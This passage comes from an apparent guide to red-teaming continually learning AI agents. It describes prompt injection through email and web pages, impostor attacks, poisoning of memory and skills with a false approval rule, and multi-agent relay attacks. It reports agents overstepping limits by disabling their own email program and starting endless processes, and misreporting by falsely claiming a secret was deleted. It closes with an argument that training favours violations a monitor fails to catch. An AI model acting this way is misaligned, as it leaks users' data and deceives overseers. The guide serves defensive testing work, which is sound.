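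This attack relied on a real mistake Ash had made. To script it, someone would have had to anticipate both the mistake and a tester who would exploit it for over an hour. During the argument, a second researcher discovered that Ash still had access to the complainant's name. Ash had deleted it from the memory file, but the current session still contained the conversation. When cleaning up after an exercise, testers should therefore end all open sessions and delete stored notes.

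### Agents that influence one another

Agents also passed on warnings. A tester asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When they later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the requests looked like an attempt to explore their file systems, and Mira said it would refuse them in future. But Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this policy in Mira's memory files. A red team should repeat the request in a new session before counting such a promise as learning.

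Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a larger exercise on an internal platform where more than 100 agents had been posting, trading and sending messages for weeks. The testers sent one agent a message disguised as a relay game. It reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed its user's private data and chose the next recipient. The message circulated for more than 12 minutes and used over 100 model calls. In another test, one agent posted a false accusation that the testers had suggested. 42 agents left 299 comments on the post, and some of these agents invented supporting evidence. In a third, the testers used three fake agents to vouch for one another, and one targeted agent added the testers' text to its own standing instructions. Microsoft Research says that testing agents in isolation can't reproduce these failures.

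### What a single session could have found

Many of the failures in *Agents of Chaos* could have been found without an open exercise. The table covers nine of the cases. Its last column is a judgement based on the published descriptions, because Shapira and colleagues did not run single-session tests for comparison.

| What happened | Could a single-session test have found it? |
|---|---|
| Jarvis refused to give out an identity number but disclosed the whole email that contained it | Yes |
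| Quinn's replies on politically sensitive subjects ended in an error from the model's provider | Yes |
| Ash disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret, then wrongly reported that the secret was gone | Yes, if the tester also checked the mailbox |
| Ash accepted an impostor as its owner | Yes, but only in a new private channel |
| Ash started two monitoring programs that would never stop | Yes, if the tester inspected the machine afterwards |
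| Doug and Mira kept ever-growing files about a stranger, whose large attachments then overloaded the email server | Partly; the growth took repeated contact |
| Ash made larger and larger concessions after a complaint | Unlikely, because the complaint was about its earlier work |
| Ash followed rules that an outsider had changed | No; the link had to last until the outsider edited the document |
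| Doug's warning changed what Mira said it would do | No; it took two agents with different experiences |

A team with little money could therefore start with single-session tests, as long as it gives the agent real tools and checks what those tools did. It could then save the open exercise for failures that depend on history or on several parties.

### Attacks that failed

The agents withstood many of the more technical attacks. One tester tried to make an agent spread hostile instructions to others by hiding them in encoded text and in an image, and by adding false signs of authority. The agent refused every time, including more than 14 variations of one approach. Ash also refused to forge the sender of an email, however harmless the tester made it sound. Jarvis, which had already disclosed private emails, would not alter the stored copies directly, although it was technically able to.

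In another failed attack, a researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor controlled the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account that the impostor had supposedly taken over. If the claim had been true, the impostor could have given the same reassuring answer. A red team should therefore examine how an agent reached a safe decision and try a version of the attack in which the same reasoning would lead to harm.

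These failures can't be used to rank attacks, because Shapira and colleagues did not record every unsuccessful attempt and different people tried different methods on different agents.

### How far the cases generalise

The set-up did not follow OpenClaw's security advice. OpenClaw's developers did not intend its agents to serve several users and advise against giving untrusted people direct access to channels such as Discord. Shapira and colleagues also gave the agents unrestricted shells. Some of the breaches might have been impossible, or less damaging, in a system that followed the advice.

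They did not try to estimate how often any failure happens. One counterexample proves that a failure is possible in that configuration. This is enough to justify including the failure in a threat model, but it doesn't show how urgent the failure is. The cases also can't show which model is safer. Ash was involved in seven of the eleven main cases, but it may have received the most attention, and the agents that used Claude had a different owner and server from those that used Kimi.

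### Estimating what nobody has found yet

At the end of an open exercise, the team has a list of successful attacks and wants to know how much is missing from it. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked on a similar problem during the Second World War, while breaking German Enigma ciphers at Bletchley Park. Good published their method in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next item will be of a kind nobody has seen before:

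chance of a new kind ≈ *f*₁/*n*

Here *n* is the number of items so far and *f*₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. Suppose the team has 120 successful attacks of 11 kinds, and 4 of those kinds occurred once. The chance that the next successful attack is of a new kind is about 4/120, or 3.3%.

This works because one of the 120 successes, removed at random, can be treated as the next one. It would be new to the team only if its kind appeared nowhere among the other 119, which is true of 4 of the 120. If *p*ᵢ is the chance that a success is of kind *i*, then the chance of a new kind after *n* successes is, on average, the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n* over all kinds. The average value of *f*₁/*n* is the same sum with *n* − 1 in place of *n*. The two averages differ by at most 1/*n*, which is 0.8 percentage points here.

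A single estimate can be much further out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds whatever the mixture of kinds. At 95% confidence and with 120 successes, the margin is

1/120 + 2.42 × √(ln 80/120) ≈ 0.47

or 47 percentage points on either side. The guarantee has to cover the worst case, so the real error is probably much smaller, but getting the margin down to 5 points would take about 10,300 successes. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes. If the next two successes repeated two of the four rare kinds, it would fall to 2/122, or 1.6%.

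The 3.3% applies only to successful attempts. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is only about 0.33%. The estimate depends on how the team sorts attacks into kinds, though not on the total of 11. If the team decided that all four rare kinds were versions of a common one, the estimate would drop to zero, so it should settle on a definition of a kind before counting. The estimate also ignores severity, and the one missing kind could be the most harmful.

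### From counting species to testing software

Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many of the insects in a forest belong to species they haven't yet caught. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, which means feeding software huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to look for crashes. The "species" are the different paths that inputs take through the code.

In Böhme's example, a fuzzer tested a library that reads images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once, which gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours it had tried 124.8 million inputs, and 95 paths had occurred exactly once, which lowers the chance to about 0.8 in a million. Finding one more path would then take roughly 1.3 million inputs, or 15 minutes. An input that caused the first crash would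 also count as taking a new path, so the chance that the next input reveals a crash is no higher than the chance that it takes a new path.

Böhme points out that such claims apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. Likewise, a red team's estimate covers only attacks that its testers might try. If nobody on the team knows how suppliers normally change their bank details, the estimate leaves out attacks that require that knowledge.

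### When testers adapt or the system changes

The Good-Turing formula assumes that each success is an independent draw from the same mixture, but human testers rarely work that way. If they find an easy attack and repeat it 100 times, the estimate falls from 4/120 (3.3%) to 4/220 (1.8%), although the team has learned nothing about the attacks it hasn't found. The attempts of the tester who rewrote Ash's constitution after each refusal weren't independent either, since each one responded to the last.

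Many fuzzers adapt too, by building on inputs that reached new code. Böhme found that the estimates still worked reasonably well for one such fuzzer on six programs. But according to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), later research showed that existing methods significantly underestimate the risk from undiscovered bugs when fuzzers adapt. An AI red team that stops because its estimate looks low could also be underestimating the remaining risk.

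A more basic problem is that attack results can become outdated when the system changes. On Microsoft Research's platform, the attacks started a discussion among the agents, and one agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post. Other agents later used its language to refuse attacks that had worked before, so the earlier successes no longer reflected how the system behaved. Changes such as installing a new tool can also make new kinds of attack possible, which a count of past successes cannot predict.

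Repeated checking is a risk here too, because the team may stop on a day when the estimate happens to be low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a stopping rule that accounts for this. The rule works like a series of bets that the next session will show no new kind of failure.

In a simple version, the team wants 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind in the next session is below 10%. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.05 after each session with nothing new, or by 0.55 after each session with a new kind. While the true chance is 10% or more, the score doesn't grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can stop when the score reaches 20. This takes 62 sessions if nothing new appears, and about 13 more for every new kind. With 11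 new kinds along the way, it takes 208 sessions.

The full method spreads the bets over different sizes and starting times, so that a burst of early discoveries drains less of the account. Li and colleagues tested it on records of real coding sessions, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

The guarantee holds only if sessions are drawn at random from an unchanging mixture of use and the chance of new failures never rises. Li and colleagues explain that if this chance could change arbitrarily between sessions, past sessions would provide no information about the next one. An update to a continually learning system can raise the chance in this way. The office team could apply the rule to disposable copies of one checkpoint, using requests drawn at random from ordinary work, but the result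 would cover only that checkpoint under ordinary use.

### Whom to invite and for how long

The impersonation case is a good reason to invite several people to try the same idea independently. All the testers in *Agents of Chaos* were AI researchers, and people who handle invoices may think of different attacks. For the office assistant, a useful group would include someone from accounts, a security specialist, a person with no technical background, and an outsider who plays a supplier and has only an email address. Two or three others should use the assistant for their work, so that it builds up a realistic history. Automated attackers can try more variations, but their messages are less likely to reflect how colleagues in this office ask for favours.

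Testers should work separately at first, because sharing findings early encourages everyone to copy the first success. They can exchange findings halfway through, and new testers should join then. Any reward should be for new kinds of failure, because paying for every success would encourage repetition.

Two weeks is a reasonable minimum for testing an agent whose memory changes daily. The logs of *Agents of Chaos* begin on 2 February. The successful impersonation took place on 10 February and the constitution attack on 11 February, so a one-week exercise would have missed both. The office assistant also retrains every month, so testers need about six weeks to attack it both before and after a training run.

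### What to log and when to stop

The team should log every attempt, including failures, with the time, tester, channel, session and intended effect. It should also save the memory files, linked documents and list of running programs each day, because agents' own reports are unreliable. The agent Ash, for example, announced that it had deleted a secret email that was still in the mailbox. When several agents are involved, the team needs logs that let it trace each message from one agent to the next. In one of Microsoft Research's tests, an agent reworded the attacker's request, and the receiving agent could not tell where the request had come from.

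Good logs also let researchers correct mistakes. In the first version of *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues reported that two agents had talked to each other for at least nine days. In the current version, which links to the logs, they say the conversation lasted about an hour before the agents ended it themselves. The Decoder's article *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* still gives the nine-day figure.

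The team should set an end date in advance and pause earlier if the exercise affects outsiders. Ash named the researchers in a post on Moltbook, the public network for agents, so the consequences had already spread beyond the laboratory. The team should also pause if it can't read the logs as fast as they accumulate, because it might miss a reason to stop.

If new kinds of failure become rare before the end date, the team should first bring in new testers or try a neglected channel. If that turns up nothing new, the team can end the exercise early and spend the remaining time repeating the most serious findings on paired copies to estimate how often each one happens. After a major update, the team should start a new count of failure kinds instead of adding to the old one.

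## Running automated attackers that learn alongside the system

People need weeks to organise and run an open exercise, and the assistant may have changed again by the time they finish. An automated attacker can start afresh after every update. Most designs use a loop with six steps:

1. An attacking model proposes an attack, such as a message or a document.
2. The target system responds.
3. A judge, usually another model, scores how harmful the response is.
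4. Successful attacks go into an archive.
5. The defenders use the archive to update the target, by training it, adding rules to a filter or repairing code.
6. The attacker starts again on the updated target.

The attacker usually repeats the first four steps many times between updates and learns from the scores. As in a paired-copy exercise, the team should use a test copy and restore its checkpoint before each attempt. Training the live system on the archive would carry its own risks.

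### Why a fixed attacker goes stale

An attacker that learns from scores concentrates on whatever works best at the time. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give a formula for this. Let *r*(*x*) be the judge's estimate of the probability that the target's reply to request *x* is harmful. Training rewards the attacker for a high *r*(*x*) and penalises it for writing unnatural text. The ideal attacker under these rules produces request *x* with a probability proportional to

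*p*(*x*) × e^(*r*(*x*)/*β*)

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that an ordinary language model would write *x*, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose two kinds of attack are equally natural and score 0.9 and 0.5. With *β* at 0.1, the attacker uses the first kind about 55 (e⁴) times as often as the second, or 98% of the time. The defenders then train the target until the first kind scores 0.1. If the attacker stays the same, its average success rate falls from 89% to 11%. If it retrains on the new target, it switches to the second kind and succeeds 49% of the time. A team that kept the old attacker would greatly overestimate the improvement.

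A team should run both a frozen attacker and a retrained one on every checkpoint, with the same number of attempts, and report both success rates. The frozen attacker is useful for checking that old weaknesses stay fixed, but only the retrained one has much chance of finding a weakness that the system acquired through its own learning.

### Four designs compared

Yun and colleagues train both the attacker and the target. Shi, Yang and colleagues show in *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026) that the same loop can work on models that read images. In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a version that changes no weights, in which a "red" agent attacks and a "blue" agent repairs the defences. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) study only the attacker in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*.

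| Study | How the attacker searches | How the defence changes | Targets | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Trains on the judge's scores | The target trains to refuse the attacks found so far | Four text models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights | Five rounds |
| Shi and colleagues | Rewords and recombines successful attacks | The target trains on archived attacks and harmless dialogues | Two image-and-text models with 7 to 8 billion weights | Three rounds |
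| Huang and colleagues | Revises its attack after each failure | The blue agent adds filter rules or repairs code | A chatbot behind a filter; a pharmacy's web application | Four rounds for the filter, five for the code |
| Zymet and colleagues | Learns which known requests and tactics work together | It does not change | Three text models with 7 to 70 billion weights | 10,000 attempts |

Yun and colleagues designed their loop to steer the attacker away from the attacks it used most. After each round of safety training, they reset the attacker to its original weights and cleared its record of past successes. They trained the final target on attacks from all five rounds together, because a series of separate updates might favour the latest attacks. With the smallest target, the extra safety training added 78 minutes to a run of about 22.5 hours.

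They then compared this attacker with an earlier one whose target stays fixed during the search. Each attacker faced a target that had trained on the other's attacks. The new attacker succeeded in 31.28% of attempts and the old one in 0.07%. The paper presents this as a more than 400-fold improvement, but the attackers faced different targets, so the ratio is hard to interpret. The 31% rate alone is good evidence that training on the old attacker's attacks left large gaps in the target's defences.

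The fairest comparison for Shi and colleagues' loop is with ordinary safety training on a fixed set of examples. On harmful dialogues from a collection that their attacker hadn't used, attacks on the newer model succeeded 17.9% of the time before any extra training, 13.2% after ordinary training and 5.1% after the loop. On the older and weaker model, the rates were 66.7%, 39.5% and 34.2%. The loop lowered the success rate more than ordinary training did on both models, but on the older model ordinary training alone achieved most of the reduction.

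In Huang and colleagues' filter experiment, the share of harmful requests for which the defence held rose from 0% to 45% over four rounds. The attacker could make up to 30 attempts per request, and the average number needed for a successful attack rose from 1.5 to 11. At list prices for the models, the four rounds would have cost about $11.

The initial filter blocked 96% of prompts from one public benchmark but stopped none of the adaptive attacks, in which the attacker could revise its attempts. A team that relied on the benchmark would have seen almost no need for the exercise. The final filter blocked 99% of prompts from that benchmark and 100% from another, but adaptive attacks still got through on 55% of harmful requests.

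Zymet and colleagues' attacker chooses from about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 tactics that other researchers had collected from the internet. One request and two tactics can combine in more than 8 trillion ways, so the attacker can't try them all. Before each attempt, a small neural network scores 500 random combinations and picks one, using an adjustable balance between likely success and the value of trying something unfamiliar. The table shows the results of 10,000 attempts on Llama 3 70B.

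| Method | Successful attempts | Different requests among the successes |
|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | 876 | 864 |
| Learning, with more exploration | 1,552 | 1,321 |
| Learning, with more repetition of what works | 4,500 | 1,052 |

The third method has by far the highest success rate, about three times the second's, but the second found weaknesses across more requests. The second is therefore the better choice for a team that wants to know how widely a system fails.

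In the same study, the third method trained on a smaller model, Mistral 7B, and then attacked Llama 3 70B without further learning. It succeeded in 25% of attempts instead of 45%. When it trained on Llama 3 70B and attacked Mistral 7B, its success rate barely fell. An old attacker can therefore remain useful after the model changes, but the team can't tell how useful without training a new one for comparison.

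### A defender that learned during the attack

In these designs the target changes only between rounds of attack, if at all. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested a target that learns while in use. The target, Qwen3-8B, had to follow an operator's complicated rules while a second model tried to make it break them over several turns of conversation. The attacker adapted as the target improved.

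With learning switched off, the adaptive attacker reduced the target system's compliance from 54.3% to 27.2%. With learning on, the system stored each conversation with an automatic score, trained a small addition to its weights and loaded the result into the running model. After 100 scenarios in five groups, the best of three training methods gave 75.2% compliance across all the scenarios. Putting past examples in the model's context instead of changing its weights gave 24.1%, slightly worse than no learning.

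The 75.2% includes scenarios the system had trained on. Compliance averaged 61.2% on groups it had not yet reached. This is a better guide to how it would handle new attacks, although the average includes early checkpoints.

Fallah and colleagues also measured forgetting. For each of the first four groups, they took the highest compliance at any checkpoint after the system had trained on that group, subtracted the final compliance, and averaged the differences. The best training method lost an average of 4.2 points, compared with 8.9 for examples in context.

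Learning during an attack can also go wrong. With one of the other training methods, reusing old conversations for up to 25 updates improved the results, but reusing them for up to 50 made training unstable. The system also depended on an automatic check that determined whether each reply followed the rules. The office assistant has no such check for most of its work. Ratings from the people it talks to would be a poor substitute, because an attacker could supply them.

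### Trained attackers at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to target the agent in its Atlas browser. The agent reads web pages and clicks on the user's behalf. Before choosing an attack, the attacker can test a draft in a simulator, read the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the draft. It has an advantage over outside attackers because they don't see the agent's reasoning.

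OpenAI's automated attacker found attacks that led the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. In one example, a hostile email was already in the user's inbox when the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent instead sent the chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports, but doesn't say how many or how often they worked.

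In response to a newly discovered class of attacks, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent and strengthened the safeguards around it. Every Atlas user had the new version by the time OpenAI published its account. OpenAI calls this a rapid response loop, but gives no dates for the discovery or the fix.

智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports results for Anvil, an automated red-teaming system that Anthropic built on Claude. In 23 of 24 biosecurity set-ups, Anvil found more severe ways past the safeguards than human testers had, and it tied with them in the remaining one. In cybersecurity, it got past the safeguards in 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours. It also found its first substantial leak of a model's reasoning after 435 requests, compared with about 102,200 for human experts.

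In one bounty programme for a biosecurity classifier, the human testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe weakness for one of eight test questions and less severe ones for three others. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) had reported the same score in October for an Anthropic system, probably Anvil, that found weaknesses within 48 hours.

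These figures measure how fast Anvil finds weaknesses, but not how fast Anthropic repairs them. If a search takes three hours and the repair takes three weeks, users remain exposed for about three weeks. The office team should record when the attacker first succeeds, when Anthropic installs a fix, and when a retrained attacker confirms that it works.

### How the loop fails

**The attacker repeats one trick.** A common measure of variety compares the meanings of whole sentences, but Yun and colleagues found that attacks could score well on it and still concentrate on a few kinds of harm. In one example, an earlier method produced several versions of a request for somebody's home address. They therefore sorted attacks into categories of harm and measured how often two attacks differ. If *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on are the shares of attacks in each category, the proportion of pairs that belong to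 different categories is

1 − (*q*₁² + *q*₂² + …)

If 90% of attacks concern privacy and 10% concern hatred, this gives 18%. Five equally common categories give 80%. For the office assistant, the categories should be the entries in the threat model, plus one for attacks that fit none of them.

A defence can forget old attacks, and the team can check for this by adding each round's successful attacks to the regression set. Huang and colleagues reran the attacks from every round on their filter and found no forgetting, since later versions blocked more of every earlier set.

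However, the method makes updates look better than they are. Every archived attack succeeded against the previous version, but some succeeded by luck. If an attack works 60% of the time, about 40% of reruns will fail even if the system hasn't changed. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) points out that success rates vary between sessions. The team should therefore also rerun the archive on the old version and count only the difference between the two versions' results as improvement.

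**The attacker and the defence overfit to each other.** The defence may learn the habits of one attacker and remain vulnerable to others. To check for this, the team needs a second attacker, built on a different model, whose successes it never uses to train the defence. If the first attacker's success rate falls from 40% to 5% but the second's falls only from 40% to 30%, the defence has mostly learned to recognise the first attacker. Attack families the loop has never used, such as those in Shi and colleagues' test, serve the same purpose with fewer resources.

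**The judge's mistakes matter more as the defence improves.** Suppose the judge correctly flags 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones. When 40% of attacks really succeed, the measured success rate is 39%, and only about 8% of the attacks in the archive are false successes. When the real rate falls to 2%, the measured rate is 6.7%, and 73% of the new attacks in the archive are false successes. The defenders would then be training the system mainly on the judge's errors. The problem could be worse in practice, because the attacker also learns which harmless replies the judge wrongly flags.

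People should therefore label a random sample of each round's successes and failures, and the team should score the final results with a judge that the attacker has never trained on. Zymet and colleagues used a separate judge when they compared their attacker with other methods. By that judge's scoring, the attacker succeeded on 93.4% of the benchmark's requests to Llama 3 70B within 150 attempts per request, so its success did not depend on fooling the judge it trained with. The human labels still matter because two automated judges can share a blind spot.

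**The defence blocks harmless requests.** Yun and colleagues' examples include a question about whether it is wrong to dislike someone of another race, which the classifier labelled as hate. Training a model to refuse such a question would make the model less useful and do little for safety. They checked that the trained model kept its scores on six general tests, such as school mathematics, but those tests would hardly show whether it had started to refuse reasonable questions on sensitive subjects.

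Shi and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests directly. They also tested each version with an added safety instruction, a defence that needs no training.

| Version of the model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.9% | 2.5% |
| Original with the safety instruction | 2.5% | 20% |
| Ordinary safety training | 7.7% | 0% |
| Ordinary safety training with the instruction | 1.25% | 40% |
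| Loop | 2.5% | 0% |
| Loop with the instruction | 1.25% | 7.5% |

The fourth version ties for best on attacks alone, but it refused two in five harmless requests. Judging from the percentages, the test probably used about 80 attacks and 40 harmless requests. A version that refused none of the 40 harmless requests could still have a true refusal rate as high as 7%.

Repairs to software can fail in the same way. Huang and colleagues compared their loop with cooperating agents that had no attacker to guide them. In up to 60% of cases, these agents stopped the attack only by breaking the application, for example by deleting an important file. The loop fixed 90% of the ten flaws by its fifth round and broke nothing, probably because the attacker's reports showed exactly where each flaw was. For the office assistant, the harmless set should include requests that closely resemble attacks, such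 as a supplier's genuine change of bank details, because rejecting every such change would not make the assistant safe in any useful sense.

### Variants of known attacks or new kinds of threat

The main objection to automated attackers is that they find many variants of known attacks but seldom find new ones. Much of the research supports this objection. Zymet and colleagues limit their attacker to known requests and tactics, and they note that an earlier system designed to invent its own tactics found only a few dozen across many trials. Huang and colleagues took their harmful requests from a public benchmark and chose ten specific software flaws in advance.

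Shi and colleagues also started from published attacks, but they tested what made the attacks improve. Against a fixed target, their search raised the attacks' success rate from 38.6% to 78.6% in its best generation. When the attacker could only reword attacks, progress soon stopped. Borrowing the structure of one family of attacks to strengthen another produced further gains, while a search within a single family hardly improved on its starting point. Combining families therefore achieved more than rewording, but it depended on the variety of attacks that people had already invented.

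OpenAI's attacker is the best evidence on the other side, because it found strategies that human testers had missed. But its published example is a new way to use a known route, prompt injection through email, which the office assistant's threat model already covers. Anvil's results show that it finds more severe weaknesses than people do, and faster, but those weaknesses need not be new kinds of threat.

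People also limit the search when they decide what the attacker can access and what the judge counts as harm. In the open exercise with Ash, an outsider persuaded the agent to save a link to a harmless document, then changed the document later. A judge that scored each reply immediately would have given the first step no credit, so an automated attacker would have had no signal to continue.

Searching for attacks with delayed effects is also slow. Zymet and colleagues could make 10,000 attempts in 10 to 12 hours because each one was scored immediately. If each attempt needed a five-week wait, the same search would take 50,000 simulated weeks. MemoryDojo showed that a search can select planted text for its effect on later tasks, but the attack route, memory, was fixed in advance.

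For now, the objection holds for new routes to harm, but it is too strong for new techniques. A team can test the objection on a copy of its own system by opening a route that the threat model omits, such as letting calendar invitations write to team notes. The people who run the attacker should not know about the route, and the attacker should have the same access as an outsider. If the attacker hasn't found the route after its usual number of attempts, the team should use the attacker to search known routes thoroughly and rely on human testers to look for new ones.

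## Revising the threat model from what was found

Suppose one of the human testers finds a new route. Playing a supplier, she emails the office assistant the minutes of a routine meeting, in which she has falsely written that the accounts department agreed to pay her invoices under €2,000 without a second approval. The assistant saves this line in its team notes. Three weeks later, a colleague who never saw the minutes asks it to pay a €1,900 invoice, and it prepares the payment without the second approval. The first threat model has an entry for false bank details but none for a false rule about the company's own checks, so this is an emerging threat.

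For each finding, the team reproduces the failure, identifies the learning channel, generalises from the instance to a class of failures, and records the conditions and consequences. It then ranks the threat, assigns a fix, reruns the attack, and adds the attack to the regression set.

### From one payment to a class of attack

To reproduce the failure, the team restores the assistant's checkpoint from the morning of the email and makes 20 pairs of copies. One copy in each pair receives the false minutes, and the other receives the same minutes without the false line. After three simulated weeks, 9 of the 20 attacked copies skip the second approval, and none of the others do.

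If the failure had not come back, the team should have kept the finding on file as unreproduced, because the checkpoint may have missed part of the state. Dismissing the finding could mean ignoring a real problem. When Anthropic reviewed Claude's training environments in spring 2026, it found that human reviewers had dismissed some alerts about real problems as false positives, according to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón*.

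Next, the team looks for the learning channel. It deletes the false note from the nine copies that failed and asks each to make another payment. Six now request the approval, but three still skip it because they had already turned the first payment into a reusable skill that leaves the approval out. The attack entered through the team notes and spread to the skill library, so deleting the note would not have ended it.

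The team changes one feature of the attack at a time to find the class it belongs to. The attack also works from another sender, in a shared file, and when the false rule lets an outside partner receive personnel files without a manager's consent. It fails when the line describes the supplier's own approval policy, which the assistant doesn't apply to its employer. The class is therefore "outside content that the assistant stores as a rule relaxing one of the company's own checks".

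"Memory poisoning" would be too broad a class, because no single test could cover it. A class as narrow as false payment limits in meeting minutes would lead to a fix that misses the personnel files. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by thezvi, makes a similar criticism of how OpenAI handled an internal model that kept circumventing its restrictions. Developers can use repeated failures to find the underlying problem, but patching each one as it appears leaves that problem in place while the model becomes more capable.

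The team can now write the entry.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | Anyone outside the company whose mail or files the assistant summarises |
| Route | Team notes, and from there the skill library |
| Preconditions | The assistant may save outside content in team notes and prepare payments; the payment system trusts it to say whether a payment needs a second approval |
| Delay | Until somebody makes a matching request; three weeks in the test |
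| Reach | One team at first, then everyone who uses the skill |
| Reversibility | The company can delete notes and skills, but may not recover the money |
| Evidence | Approval skipped in 9 of 20 attacked copies and 0 of 20 comparison copies |

The preconditions for this attack also affect other entries in the threat model. The company had assumed that a second person approved every payment, but the assistant could switch that check off. The company now needs to reassess every other entry that relied on the check, including the one for false bank details.

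### Ranking the finding

The team can't fix everything at once, so it has to rank its findings. A possible but limited starting point is *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out OpenAI's criteria for deciding which dangerous capabilities to prepare for. A risk qualifies if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or irremediable. The false approval rule meets most of these criteria, but OpenAI uses them to choose categories such as biological weapons, so they don't help much in ordering a list of office problems.

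Anthropic published a more detailed method, an early draft of a severity scale, after restoring access to its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The scale covers cybersecurity and grades *jailbreaks*, which are unusual ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores. The table's last column applies the same questions to the invented finding.

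| Axis | What it measures | The false approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Large: an outsider can get a payment past a check that used to stop it |
| Breadth | How many different tasks it works on | Moderate: at least two of the company's checks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | High: one ordinary email |
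| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Moderate: unpublished, but a supplier could stumble on it |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if a fix is unlikely soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another unresolved finding. The rule against lowering levels is useful to a company because it prevents a manager with a deadline from arguing a rating down.

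The rating also depends on when the team assigns it. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have given attackers something new in December 2021, when the flaw became public, but it gives them nothing new today because every scanner detects the flaw. In a continually learning system, the rating can also rise while the attack stays the same. If the assistant gains permission to send payments instead of only preparing them, the same false note becomes more dangerous, so the team should rescore open findings whenever the assistant gets a new tool.

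The scale doesn't completely fit memory attacks because it has no axis for how long an effect lasts or whether anyone can undo it. Anthropic also places fraud without a technical component outside the scope of the cybersecurity classifiers that the scale accompanies. The office team should add axes for persistence and difficulty of reversal. The false approval rule scores high on both, which puts it above a jailbreak that works only within one conversation.

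### Fixing it and running it again

A fix can work at any step from storing the false note to acting on it. The strongest fix is in the payment system, which should require a second approval whatever the assistant outputs, because nothing the assistant learns can change that requirement. A second fix prevents the assistant from storing company rules based on outside content until an employee confirms them. Each fix needs a named owner and a date. Someone also has to search the live system for existing false rules and skills derived from them.

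The team then repeats the original attack before trying versions adapted to the fixes. Suppose the payment system is repaired first. Payments no longer go through without approval, but the assistant still stores the false rule in 16 of 20 copies, and the version of the attack that releases personnel files still works. Anyone who counted only payments would think the problem was solved. The team also checks that the assistant still accepts a genuine policy change from the finance director.

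The team adds both the attack and the genuine policy change to the regression set. The set has to run after every change, so a three-week wait is impractical, but the team can split the attack into two quick tests. One delivers the false minutes and checks whether the assistant stores the rule. The other starts with the rule already in memory and asks for a payment. Neither tests whether the rule would survive three weeks of merging, so the team also runs the full version in the larger exercises it holds when a new tool or model is introduced.

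Fixed tests cover only known risks, so OpenAI supplements its own by observing real use and having AI agents search for new failures, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*.

### Why training on the finding can hide it

The company could also add the attack to next month's training data and reward the assistant for resisting it. This takes little effort and can make the model more robust, but it can also teach the model to avoid detection.

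Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains the danger through incentives. Consider an agent that earns a reward for finishing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If *G* is the extra reward from breaking the rule, *d* the chance of detection and *P* the penalty, training favours breaking the rule whenever

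*G* > *d* × *P*

Suppose the gain from breaking a rule, *G*, is 10 and the penalty for being caught, *P*, is 50. If the monitor catches 30% of violations, the expected penalty is 15, which exceeds the gain. But if the agent finds a way to break the rule that the monitor catches only 10% of the time, the expected penalty falls to 5 and training reinforces that behavior. Baum argues that more training can therefore make an agent less safe, and that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive.

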